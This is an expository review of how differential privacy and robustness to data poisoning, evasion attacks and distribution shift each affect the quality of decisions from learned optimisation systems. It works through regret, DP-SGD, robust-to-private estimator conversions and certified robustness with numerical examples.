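# Robustness and privacy in learned decision systems: what each costs in decision quality and how the two interact

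## What privacy, robustness and decision quality mean

### From records to a decision

A learned decision system uses data about past cases to choose an action in a new one. Delivery firms use such systems to plan routes, power companies to schedule generation, investors to balance portfolios, and aid agencies to choose which households receive money. People usually judge the decisions by their cost or benefit, but two further requirements often apply. The people whose records the system uses may have a claim to privacy. The system may also have to keep working when someone tampers with its data or when conditions change after the data is collected. Meeting either requirement changes the system's decisions and, under ordinary conditions, usually makes them somewhat worse. How much worse depends a good deal on which step between data and decision is changed.

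Take a delivery firm with records of past journeys: hour, weather, road, travel time. The firm fits a model that turns observable features, such as tomorrow's forecast, into predicted travel costs. It passes the predictions to an optimiser, a program that searches the permitted routes for the cheapest. The van sets off, and only then do the true costs appear. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, call this setting predict-then-optimise and write the optimiser as a function of the unknown parameters c:

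x*(c) = the x that minimises f(x, c), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here f is the cost, and g and h express the constraints, such as the van's capacity. The firm doesn't know the true c when it decides, so it uses a prediction ĉ and carries out x*(ĉ).

The term "learned solver" covers two kinds of neural network. The first, described in Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), goes straight from features to a decision, such as a replenishment order. The second imitates an optimiser. It takes in the parameters of a problem and returns a near-optimal solution, which saves much computation when the same kind of problem recurs.

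An attacker can intervene at every stage, and so can an operator who adds noise for the sake of privacy. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort attacks by the stage at which they occur. Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Convex Optimization*, do something similar for privacy noise. Put side by side:

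| Stage | What an attacker can do | Where privacy noise can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Insert or alter training records | Each person's data before collection, or the whole dataset before use |
| Training | Alter the model's parameters or its source code | The gradients at each training step |
| Estimate | Alter the inputs of the finished model | The statistic or prediction |
| Optimiser | Alter the inputs of a learned solver | The optimisation problem, rewritten to absorb the noise |
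| Decision | Infer private data from the result | The finished decision |

In the bottom row the attacker only reads. A published decision carries information about the data behind it. In resource allocation, the best solution lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, so a change in the constraints directly changes the optimal cost. Dvorkin and colleagues cite work on electricity markets in which researchers used optimal solutions to recover classified transmission parameters and market participants' private bids. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) point out in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* that when an aid agency gives money only to poor people, receiving the money reveals that a person is poor.

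### Regret and feasibility

Decision quality has two parts. Feasibility is whether a decision satisfies every constraint of the problem. Regret, or the optimality gap, is the extra cost of the chosen decision over the best decision available with the true data:

Regret = f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

Both terms use the true costs c. The prediction affects regret only through the decision it leads to, so reducing prediction error does not always reduce regret.

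Suppose the true costs of two routes are 10.0 and 10.4. If a model overestimates the cost of the cheaper route by 0.5, it predicts 10.5, so the optimiser chooses the other route and the firm pays 10.4 instead of 10.0, a regret of 0.4. If the true costs are instead 10 and 15, and the model overestimates the cheaper route by 4, it predicts 14. The optimiser still chooses the cheaper route, so regret is zero even though the error is eight times as large.

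With any two options, the optimiser chooses the wrong one only if the combined error in the two predictions is at least as large as the gap between the true costs. The regret then equals that gap, so it never exceeds the total prediction error. A wrong choice brings regret close to this limit when the gap is only slightly smaller than the error. When the true costs are nearly equal, mistakes are frequent but the regret from each is small.

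Larger problems behave similarly. Mandi and colleagues use a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a given capacity. Overestimating an item that belongs in the best selection, or underestimating one that doesn't, adds to the prediction error but leaves the selection unchanged. In *PolyStepOR*, Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026) derive exactly how large a disturbance can be without changing the decision, for linear problems with a finite list of possible decisions and predictions that vary linearly. For each rival decision, they divide the predicted cost gap by the fastest rate at which a disturbance could close it. No disturbance smaller than the smallest of these ratios changes the decision. They derived the result to analyse a training method, where the disturbances are deliberate changes to the model's parameters, but the same geometry applies to an attacker's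 manipulation and to privacy noise. A given amount of noise can worsen decisions in one problem without affecting them in another.

Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the regret of the resulting decision instead of on prediction error. Liu illustrates the benefit with a choice between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the other has a random cost that depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The least-squares line through the cost data puts the switch between routes near x = 4, but the right place is near x = 1. A line that fits the data visibly worse puts the switch in the right place and gives near-optimal choices.

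Training on regret is difficult because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so regret is flat almost everywhere and ordinary gradient methods have no slope to follow. Developers therefore train on smoother substitutes for regret. The method's advantage also depends on the model having the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Liu notes that when the class of models contains the true relationship, training on regret can use data less efficiently than ordinary training, because turning predictions into decisions discards much of the information in each observation.

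All this assumes that the operator knows the constraints. Mandi and colleagues restrict their survey to that case, since a predicted constraint can produce a decision that the true constraint forbids. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the weights of the knapsack items are unknown, and a selection that fits according to the predicted weights may exceed the real capacity. One remedy is to repair the decision once the truth is out and to count the cost of the repair:

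Post-hoc regret = cost of the repaired decision − cost of the best decision + penalty for the repair

The adjustment matters when comparing systems because an infeasible decision can have a better objective value than the best feasible one. Comparing objective values alone may therefore make a system that violates constraints look better than it is.

### Attacks and distribution shift

Here, robustness means the ability to maintain decision quality when the data are bad. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include resistance to privacy attacks. We need the narrower sense to keep robustness separate from privacy when asking whether the two support or obstruct each other.

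An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model to worsen its output. In well-known cases, altered road signs cause a vision system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A poisoning attack alters the training data to worsen the model learned from it. For example, a competitor who files false journey records with the delivery firm would poison its cost model. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model's overall performance, while others target a few selected cases and are harder to notice because the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

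Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and such tests are meant to measure the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker can do little more than submit queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

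An attack that causes a small prediction error can damage a decision system more than one that causes a large error. In the route example, a push of 0.5 where the costs nearly tie does more damage than a push of 4 where they do not. A test that measures only lost predictive accuracy may therefore understate or exaggerate the damage an attacker could do.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use, and it requires no attacker. Here too, the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. In Liu's example, the cost of the uncertain route rises by 5 wherever x is below 1. The two distributions are far apart by standard measures, but the best rule stays the same because drivers in those conditions should already be taking the other road. One response to both shifts and attacks is robust optimisation, which selects the decision that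 holds up best across a stated set of bad cases. The resulting loss in decision quality under expected conditions is called the price of robustness.

### Differential privacy

Protections based on informal ideas of privacy have often failed. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) open their introductory chapter on privacy with earlier attempts to protect data and why they failed. Deleting names, for example, is not enough, because anyone who holds a second dataset that lists names with the same birth dates and postcodes can match the two and restore the names.

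Differential privacy (DP) makes no assumption about what an attacker already has. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it. In the form used by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

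Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0, one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy and more noise. The term δ allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. Kamath and Ullman (2020), in *A Primer on Private Statistics*, describe a procedure that publishes a random fraction δ of the raw records. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 but completely exposes everyone whose record it publishes. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records.

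*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on a test. An attacker looks at the output and guesses whether a certain record was in the data. If P_FA is the rate of false alarms and P_MD the rate of missed detections, then

e^ε · P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ

When δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, an attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time detects a record that is present at most 5.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. The limit rises to 13.6% at ε = 1 and to about 95% at ε = 3 (from the same inequality with the two datasets exchanged), which is little protection against a well-placed attacker. *Introduction to Differential Privacy (cont.)*, course notes from the open-source project OpenDP, gives 0.01 to 1 as the typical recommendation for ε, whereas Abadi and colleagues, who train neural networks, call any single-digit value modest. Readers therefore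 learn little from a claim that a system "uses differential privacy" unless it includes the value of ε.

A privacy guarantee also means little unless the unit of protection is stated. The operator decides what counts as one record, and Abadi and colleagues protect one labelled image. If one person contributed k records, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to kε (with δ = 0). NIST notes that a lack of standards can make differential privacy hard to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), are meant to help organisations assess such claims. Even a sound guarantee does not protect people from the consequences of a study's general findings. If a study establishes that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium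 whether or not that smoker took part.

To achieve DP for a numerical result, the operator first works out its sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with scale Δ₁/ε and therefore a standard deviation of √2 · Δ₁/ε. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

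σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε

for ε below 1, and needs a positive δ. When the result is a list of numbers, Δ₁ adds up the absolute changes across the list, and Δ₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. For a single number the Laplace mechanism is the better bargain: at δ = 10⁻⁵ the Gaussian noise is about 3.4 times as wide. If one record can shift every number on the list by the same amount, the ranking reverses at about a dozen numbers, because Δ₁ grows with the length of the list and Δ₂ only with its square root.

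Two properties make these mechanisms useful as building blocks. Under composition, the ε and δ of separate releases add up in the simplest accounting, so an operator can keep the total within a privacy budget. Under post-processing, any computation on a private output keeps the same guarantee if it does not go back to the records. In predict-then-optimise, the firm can therefore pass private cost estimates to any optimiser, and the resulting route has the same privacy guarantee as the estimates.

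However, the property does not protect the quality of that route. A small error may change the optimiser's choice or make its plan infeasible. The property is also not enough when the constraints themselves contain private data, because the optimiser then uses the records again. Dvorkin and colleagues address this case by including the noise in the optimisation problem through chance constraints, which require a constraint to hold with at least a stated probability.

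Some decisions cannot satisfy the standard definition. If the full list of aid recipients had to be differentially private, the aid a household received could hardly depend on its own need. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore use a relaxation called joint DP. The agency tells each household only its own result, and the guarantee limits what all the other households could learn about that household by pooling their results.

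*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed trust models, which differ in who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted curator holds the raw data and adds noise to the results. Local DP protects each person's or device's data before it is sent to anyone. A classic example is a survey about an embarrassing habit, in which each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. The probability of answering "yes" is 3/4 if the true answer is "yes" and 1/4 if it is "no", so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Distributed models lie between the central and local models and typically replace the trusted curator with several parties or cryptography.

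### Training a model with DP-SGD

The mechanisms above need a known sensitivity, and for the finished parameters of a neural network nobody has a useful, tight figure. Abadi and colleagues point out that noise calibrated to the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, protects each step of training instead. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a few examples, computes the gradient, i.e. the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. DP-SGD proceeds as follows:

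1. Draw a random group, including each of the N training examples with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the group.
3. Clip: scale any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C, and leave shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the result.
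6. Record the privacy spent, and repeat. After T steps, report the total ε and δ.

Clipping provides the bounded sensitivity that the network lacks, because no example can now move the sum by more than C. Each update is then a Gaussian mechanism, and the model built from the updates is also private, because post-processing preserves privacy.

The bookkeeping in step 6 can greatly change the reported ε. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps in which each example has a 1% chance of entering each group, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss more closely and gives ε ≈ 1.26. The algorithm and noise are the same in both cases, so the lower figure comes entirely from a better proof. A reported ε is thus an upper bound on the leakage, and its size depends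 partly on how tight the analysis is.

DP-SGD can harm a model because clipping shrinks the gradients of unusual examples and the noise adds random error to every step. With C = 1, σ = 4 and groups of 600, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.0067. But in a model with a million parameters, the full noise vector has a length of about 6.7, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most about 1. Much, but not all, of this noise cancels over thousands of steps. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DP-SGD often degrades performance significantly, and that results are highly sensitive to the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate, batch size and even the activation function. A poor result with DP-SGD may therefore reflect poor tuning as well as the effects of clipping and noise.

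### Protections other than noise

Coarsening replaces detailed data with cruder data, such as data on districts instead of households. Jacobsen and Kohli compare aid programmes that target individuals with programmes that give aid to whole districts, starting with the worst off. If a tenth of the people in the selected districts do not need the aid, district-level targeting loses at most a tenth of the benefit that ideally placed payments could bring. In their model, it is more efficient than individual targeting when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual need is hard to predict. Under those conditions, coarsening may both improve decisions and reduce the collection of personal data.

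Suppression withholds records or table cells that would single someone out, typically those of very small groups. It worsens decisions about unusual cases, for which data were already scarce. Data minimisation means collecting only the data the task requires and deleting it afterwards. Not collecting a feature removes the risk of leaking it, but also any improvement it could have made to predictions.

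Finally, an operator can leave the data on people's own devices. In federated learning, clients train a model jointly by sending updates to a server, which combines them. The raw records stay on the devices, but the finished model can still reveal them. Vassilev and colleagues note that even training methods that keep data confidential may leave a model open to attackers who query it. A malicious client can also sabotage the model by sending a harmful update. Storing the finished model on phones adds another risk because, as Abadi and colleagues observe, one must assume that hostile parties can inspect its parameters. None of these four protections comes with an ε unless the operator also adds noise.

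### How much error the noise adds

The loss of accuracy from privacy is easiest to see in an average. Suppose an agency wants the mean of n records, each between 0 and 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and sets ε = 0.1. Replacing one record can change the mean by at most 10/n, so the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 · (10/n)/0.1, or about 141/n. Even without this noise, the mean would have a sampling error of 3/√n, because the n people are only a sample. The two errors are independent, so their variances add.

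| Records | Laplace noise | Sampling error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.033 |

At 100 records, privacy makes the estimate nearly five times as uncertain. At 10,000 it adds about a tenth.

The two columns shrink at different rates because sampling error falls as 1/√n and privacy noise falls as 1/n. Sampling error comes from n individual deviations that partly cancel, so their sum grows like √n, and dividing by n leaves 1/√n. Privacy noise is a single draw, just wide enough to hide one record, and one record's influence on a mean falls as 1/n. Ten times as many records therefore cut the noise by a factor of ten and the sampling error by a factor of about 3.2. The two are equal at roughly 2,200 records in this example. With ε = 1 they would be equal at 22, because the break-even number varies with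 1/ε². The permitted range matters just as much as ε. If records could run up to 100 with the same spread of 3, the noise would be ten times as large and the sampling error would be unchanged.

Better mechanisms cannot remove this pattern. Kamath and Ullman consider estimating the mean of d quantities and show that the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is a sampling term of d/n plus a privacy term of order d²/(ε²n²), up to logarithmic factors. They prove this by showing that if a published mean is too accurate, someone with one person's data can test whether that person is in the sample, which DP rules out. The two terms are equal at about d/ε² records, so a system that estimates a hundred quantities needs about a hundred times as many records as one that estimates a single quantity before privacy stops being the main source of error.

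When analysts use a random subsample, uncertainty about who is included permits a larger ε for the noise. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) finds that, for a mean, subsampling reduces the noise only at extremely small ε, even before counting the additional sampling error.

Privacy noise makes a wrong decision more likely, but the effect shrinks as the amount of data grows. Suppose two routes have true mean costs of 5.0 and 5.4 on the same scale, and the firm estimates each from n journeys by different people, again with ε = 0.1. With 100 journeys per route, sampling error alone makes the firm choose the costlier route about 17% of the time, and the privacy noise raises this to about 41%. With 1,000 journeys per route, the noise raises the chance of a mistake from about 0.14% to 4.7%, and expected regret, at 0.4 per mistake, from 0.0006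 to 0.019. With 10,000 journeys per route, the noise still adds a tenth to the error of each estimate, but the chance of a mistake is negligible with or without it.

Jacobsen and Kohli obtain a comparable result for aid. They bound the regret of a private district-level programme by a coarsening term, which would exist without privacy protection, plus a term for the error in the noisy district statistics. As the programme grows, the regret that privacy adds vanishes relative to the non-private version, and the privacy parameter has little effect on whether an agency should target districts or individuals.

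## What theory says when one party holds the data

### How privacy limits poisoning

The noise that makes a private system choose the wrong route more often also limits how much forged records can change its choices. When one curator holds the data, DP limits the influence of a forged record as it does any other. Poisoning k records amounts to making k single-record changes. Each change multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε). Researchers call this extension to several records group privacy.

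Let C be any cost that depends on the system's output and is never negative, such as regret. Its expected value is the area under its tail probabilities:

E[C] = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C > a] da

Poisoning raises each of those probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the area grows by no more than that:

E[C after poisoning] ≤ e^(kε) · E[C on clean data]

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) let C measure how far the trained model is from the attacker's target. They proved that an attack on k records cannot reduce the expected value of C below e^(−kε) times its clean value. Their attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn. Swapping the clean and poisoned datasets in this lower bound gives the upper bound above. If C is 1 when a decision violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, that upper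 bound limits the probability of an infeasible decision.

The strength of the guarantee depends on kε, where k is the number of forged records. With ten forged records, the factor e^(kε) is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 but about 22,000 at ε = 1, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. At ε = 8, a modest value for DP-SGD, a single forged record gives a factor of about 3,000. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether such models resist poisoning in practice.

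The bound also limits only the ratio of the error rate under attack to the error rate on clean data. Take the two routes with mean costs of 5.0 and 5.4 again, with 1,000 journeys each and ε = 0.1. On clean data, a firm using DP picks the costlier route about 4.7% of the time, and group privacy caps the rate after ten forgeries at about 13%. The actual worst case is about 10%. Costs lie between 0 and 10, so ten changed records move a mean by at most 0.1, which narrows the gap between the routes from 0.4 to 0.3. The error rate of a firm that uses the plain means rises from 0.14% to about 1.3%. That ninefold increase is more than DP would permit, but the firm still errs less often under attack than the DP firm does on clean data. Much of the protection here comes from the cap on each record's value, which DP mechanisms of this kind need but a firm can impose without adding noise.

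When δ is positive, the cost must also have an upper limit C_max, because the guarantee may fail exactly where the cost is highest. The bound becomes

E[C after poisoning] ≤ e^(kε) · E[C] + C_max · δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For ten records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the extra term is 0.016% of C_max at ε = 0.1 and about 13% at ε = 1. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so the attacks may have been weak or the bound may be loose.

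### From a robust estimator to a private answer

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied estimators that withstand bad records. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) were the first to build private estimators from them. For a median, their algorithm divides the number line into narrow bins, computes how many records would have to change to push the median out of its bin, and adds noise to that count. If the noisy count is too low, the algorithm stops without an answer. Otherwise it releases the median with Laplace noise scaled to the width of a bin. The algorithm needs this test because robustness theorems assume well-behaved data, while privacy has to hold for every dataset.

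This "propose-test-release" method works for many estimators but wastes accuracy. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, put the loss at a factor of about 1/ε compared with their own conversion. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same conversion independently. It treats the robust estimator as a black box:

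1. List the candidate answers.
2. Give each candidate a score, the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return it. If answers vary continuously, landing within a small tolerance counts.
3. Draw one candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2), and publish it.

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each candidate's weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the total by which the weights are divided. The probability of any answer changes by at most e^ε, as DP requires. (Hopkins and colleagues leave out the division by 2, so their version satisfies DP with 2ε.)

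Suppose the delivery firm wants a private median of 1,001 journey times, recorded in whole minutes, and allows any answer from 0 to 120. The times are spread evenly from 20 to 30 minutes, 91 journeys at each value, so the median is 25. For 26 to become the median, at least 501 journeys must take 26 minutes or more. At present 455 do, so the score of 26 is 46. With ε = 0.1:

| Candidate | Records to change | Weight of each | Probability |
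|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| 24 or 26 | 46 | 0.10 | 17% together |
| 23 or 27 | 137 | 0.001 | 0.2% together |
| Below 20 or above 30 | 501 | 10⁻¹¹ | about one in a billion together |

The Laplace mechanism would be useless for the same task. If 501 journeys took 0 minutes and 500 took 120, changing one record could move the median from 0 to 120. The sensitivity is therefore 120 minutes, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,700 minutes. The noise must be this large even when the real dataset looks nothing like that one. The scores, by contrast, are computed on the real data, where many records would have to change to move the median far.

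The method still needs enough records. With 99 journeys spread in the same way, the score of the answer 26 drops to 5, and the score of each absurd answer drops to 50. Each absurd answer is still unlikely, but the 110 of them have a combined probability of 65%.

### How accurate the private answer is

The same contest between the number of bad candidates and the penalty on each governs the general result. Let α(η) be the robust estimator's worst error when an attacker corrupts a fraction η of the records, let d be the number of quantities to estimate, and let β be the chance that this error guarantee fails. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the private answer lies within 2α(η₀) of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2β if, for every η between η₀ and 1,

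n ≥ [d · ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β) + O(ln(ηn))] / (ηε)

A candidate with score ηn is one the estimator would return if ηn records were changed, so robustness places it within 2α(η) of the truth. The logarithm multiplied by d measures how many such candidates there are compared with good ones, and each is penalized by a factor of e^(−εηn). Estimating more quantities enlarges the space of wrong answers, so it takes more records to outweigh them.

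The private estimator's error is a few times the robust estimator's error at a corruption level of roughly d/(nε) multiplied by logarithmic factors. Asi and colleagues give explicit constants. Suppose n = 10,000, ε = 0.1, the permitted range is 1,000 times the desired precision, and a 1% chance of failure is acceptable. For one quantity, the robust estimator has to withstand corruption of 2.3% of the records, which a median does easily. For 100 quantities the figure is 139%, which no estimator can withstand, and the firm needs about a million records to reduce it to 1.4%.

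For the mean of d normally distributed quantities with known spread, the theorem leads to a requirement of order

n ≈ d/α² + d/(αε) + d · ln(R)/ε

where α is now the desired error and R limits how far from zero the mean may lie. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the others are the cost of privacy. No private method can do better by more than a constant factor. For other measures of error the conversion wastes data. If only the largest error in any one coordinate matters, the general theorem asks for about d/(αε) records for privacy, while a closer analysis by Hopkins and colleagues brings the dependence on d down to d^(2/3).

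Private and robust estimation of a single quantity are nearly the same problem. Asi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable error under ε-DP equals, up to constant factors, the best achievable error when an attacker corrupts a fraction of about ln(n)/(nε) of the data. In d dimensions, their two bounds can differ by a factor of d.

These theorems concern the error of an estimate. In a choice between two options, a bound on that error also bounds regret, but it does not guarantee that the decision is feasible when the estimate enters a constraint.

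### When a private estimator is robust in return

Group privacy by itself protects against about 1/ε forged records, whatever the size of the dataset. The goal in robust statistics is stronger, to tolerate forgery of a fixed share of the data, such as 5%. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, show when a private algorithm meets that standard. If the algorithm gives a bad answer with probability β on clean data, it does so with probability at most e^(kε) · β after k records are changed. If β is small enough, this bound stays low even when k is a fixed share of the data.

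The private median shows how strongly the bound depends on β. On the 1,001 journeys, it returns an answer outside the range of 20 to 30 minutes about once in a billion runs. An attacker who changes 100 records, a tenth of the data, can multiply that rate by at most 22,000, to about 0.003%. If the answer must instead be within one minute of the true median, the failure rate without an attack is 0.2%. Multiplying that by 22,000 gives more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

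To tolerate a fixed share of corrupted records at a fixed ε, β has to shrink exponentially as n grows. Running an algorithm many times and combining the answers usually lowers its failure rate, but here each additional run weakens the privacy guarantee. Commonly used values of δ can also make the bound uninformative. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 0.1 and 100 changed records, the δ term alone exceeds 1, even for an algorithm that never fails on clean data. Georgiev and Hopkins note that the best private algorithms often have small enough failure rates under pure DP (δ = 0). According to Hopkins and colleagues, most earlier private algorithms that run in reasonable time do not.

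### What a computer can calculate

For a median, the scores can be computed by sorting the records and counting. For a general estimator, computing them requires searching through all possible altered datasets, which takes time that grows exponentially. For some problems, Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces it with a larger convex problem solvable in polynomial time. They use the method to privately estimate the mean and covariance of a high-dimensional normal distribution from nearly the fewest records possible. The resulting algorithms also withstand a nearly optimal share of corrupted data.

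Some problems probably have no such shortcut. In sparse mean estimation, only k of the d coordinates of the mean differ from zero. With unlimited computing time, about k · ln(d) records are enough, even for a method that is both private and robust. Under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, fast robust methods need about k² records. Georgiev and Hopkins showed that a version of this limit also applies to private estimation, because very reliable private algorithms are automatically robust. A fast private algorithm for the problem must therefore use more data or fail more often.

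Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, extend the method to cases where the analyst starts with a prior belief about the unknown quantity. The best non-private estimate is then the posterior mean, which for a normal prior centred on zero is the sample average pulled towards zero. A private version therefore has to track the average of this particular sample, which a single extreme record can move any distance. To handle this, Chen and colleagues design estimators that recover the average of the uncorrupted sample from a corrupted copy, then apply the conversion from robustness to privacy.

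Chen and colleagues give the first polynomial-time private methods for estimating a normal mean and for linear regression whose mean squared error approaches the non-private optimum as the data grow. In the simplest case, privacy adds an error of order d/(εn) if computing time is unlimited, and a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)) if the algorithm must run in polynomial time. With d = 100 quantities, n = 10,000 records and ε = 1, these terms are about 0.01 and 0.03, compared with an ordinary sampling error of 0.1 (leaving out constants and logarithms). Chen and colleagues also give evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the second term when the permitted failure rate is exponentially small in d. The prior also helps reduce the error that privacy adds, because it shows which directions in the data are still uncertain and the algorithm can use its privacy budget there.

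### Testing the slogan "robustness implies privacy"

The slogan is false if taken literally. The median of an odd number of records resists corruption of almost half the data, but it is also the exact value of one person's record, so publishing it unaltered discloses that value.

Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, identify two gaps between robustness and privacy. Robustness makes sense only under assumptions about where the data come from, whereas privacy must hold for any dataset. A robust estimator also only has to resist outliers, while a private one must hide the influence of ordinary records too. Their method closes both gaps for robust estimators that meet two further conditions. The estimator must produce weights on the records that show its answer is sound, and it must choose those weights by minimising a strongly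 convex function, whose minimum moves only slightly when one record changes. Adding noise scaled to that movement then gives privacy. The method needs on the order of d⁸ records for a d-dimensional normal distribution, which Hopkins and colleagues later reduced to about d².

The score-based conversion requires less of the estimator, but for pure DP it needs a limit on the range of possible answers. Without one, the scores of distant candidates stop rising and the probability spreads over infinitely many of them. Hopkins and colleagues can drop the limit by accepting a positive δ, but the estimator must then be stable on every dataset or return no answer. They prove that a sufficiently robust estimator can be turned into an accurate private one, because the random draw provides privacy and robustness keeps the draw close to the truth.

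### Evasion needs noise in a different place

None of this protects a finished model against altered inputs. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) obtains that protection by applying DP to a single input, such as an image, with the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. The scale of the noise depends on how much a change in the input can change the values to which the noise is added. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so the network's scores for the possible labels are differentially private with respect to the pixels.

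At prediction time the system runs the network many times with fresh noise and averages the scores. Within the attack size for which the noise was designed, an attacker can lower the expected score of the leading label by a factor of at most e^ε and raise a rival's by the same factor, apart from small δ terms. The prediction therefore cannot change if

leading score > e^(2ε) · runner-up score + (1 + e^ε) · δ

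Suppose the leading label scores 0.80 and the next 0.15, with δ = 0 and noise that gives ε = 0.5 against changes of size 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.41, so the prediction is certified. For changes twice as large, ε doubles and the right-hand side becomes 1.11, so the certificate fails. The largest size that passes, about 0.17, is the prediction's certified radius. Because the system estimates the average scores from a finite number of runs, the certificate holds with a high probability chosen in advance.

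If a learned solver picks from a fixed list of routes, each route is a label. An attack within the certified radius therefore cannot change which route the solver picks, so it cannot increase the decision's regret.

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified about 60% of test images correctly and certified those predictions against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 268,000 values, such a change alters each by only 0.0002, about a twentieth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69%. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs of the network and 42 times the normal computing time, although 25 runs were enough for a prediction without a certificate. Later work on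 randomised smoothing keeps the noise and the averaging but uses a more direct argument to certify predictions against larger changes.

Privacy for the training records gives no certificate of this kind. DP limits how much the choice of model depends on any one record, but not how much the trained model's output can change when its input changes slightly. For example, a model chosen before any data is collected satisfies DP with ε = 0, yet a tiny change to an image may still flip its answer. A robustness certificate does not protect the training records either. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) notes that PixelDP leaves the training data unprotected. An operator who wants both protections has to secure both training and prediction.

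### Repeated decisions in a changing environment

So far the data were complete before anyone made a decision. A firm that sends out vans every day instead learns from its own choices, and it sees the cost of only the route it took. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) studies such a learner over T rounds. Conditions may change between rounds, within a set of possibilities that the learner does not know exactly. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best single decision in hindsight.

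Their central quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, captures how much a learner can lose because it cannot tell two situations apart. In simplified form it is

dec(r) = max over M̄, min over p, max over M of E[V_M(π_M) − V_M(π)], subject to E[H²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ r²

Here p is the distribution from which the learner draws its decision π, V_M(π) is the value of that decision if the true situation is M, and π_M is the best decision in M. H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily observations distinguish M from a reference situation M̄. The coefficient is large when, for every sensible p, some M is hard to distinguish from M̄ but requires a different decision.

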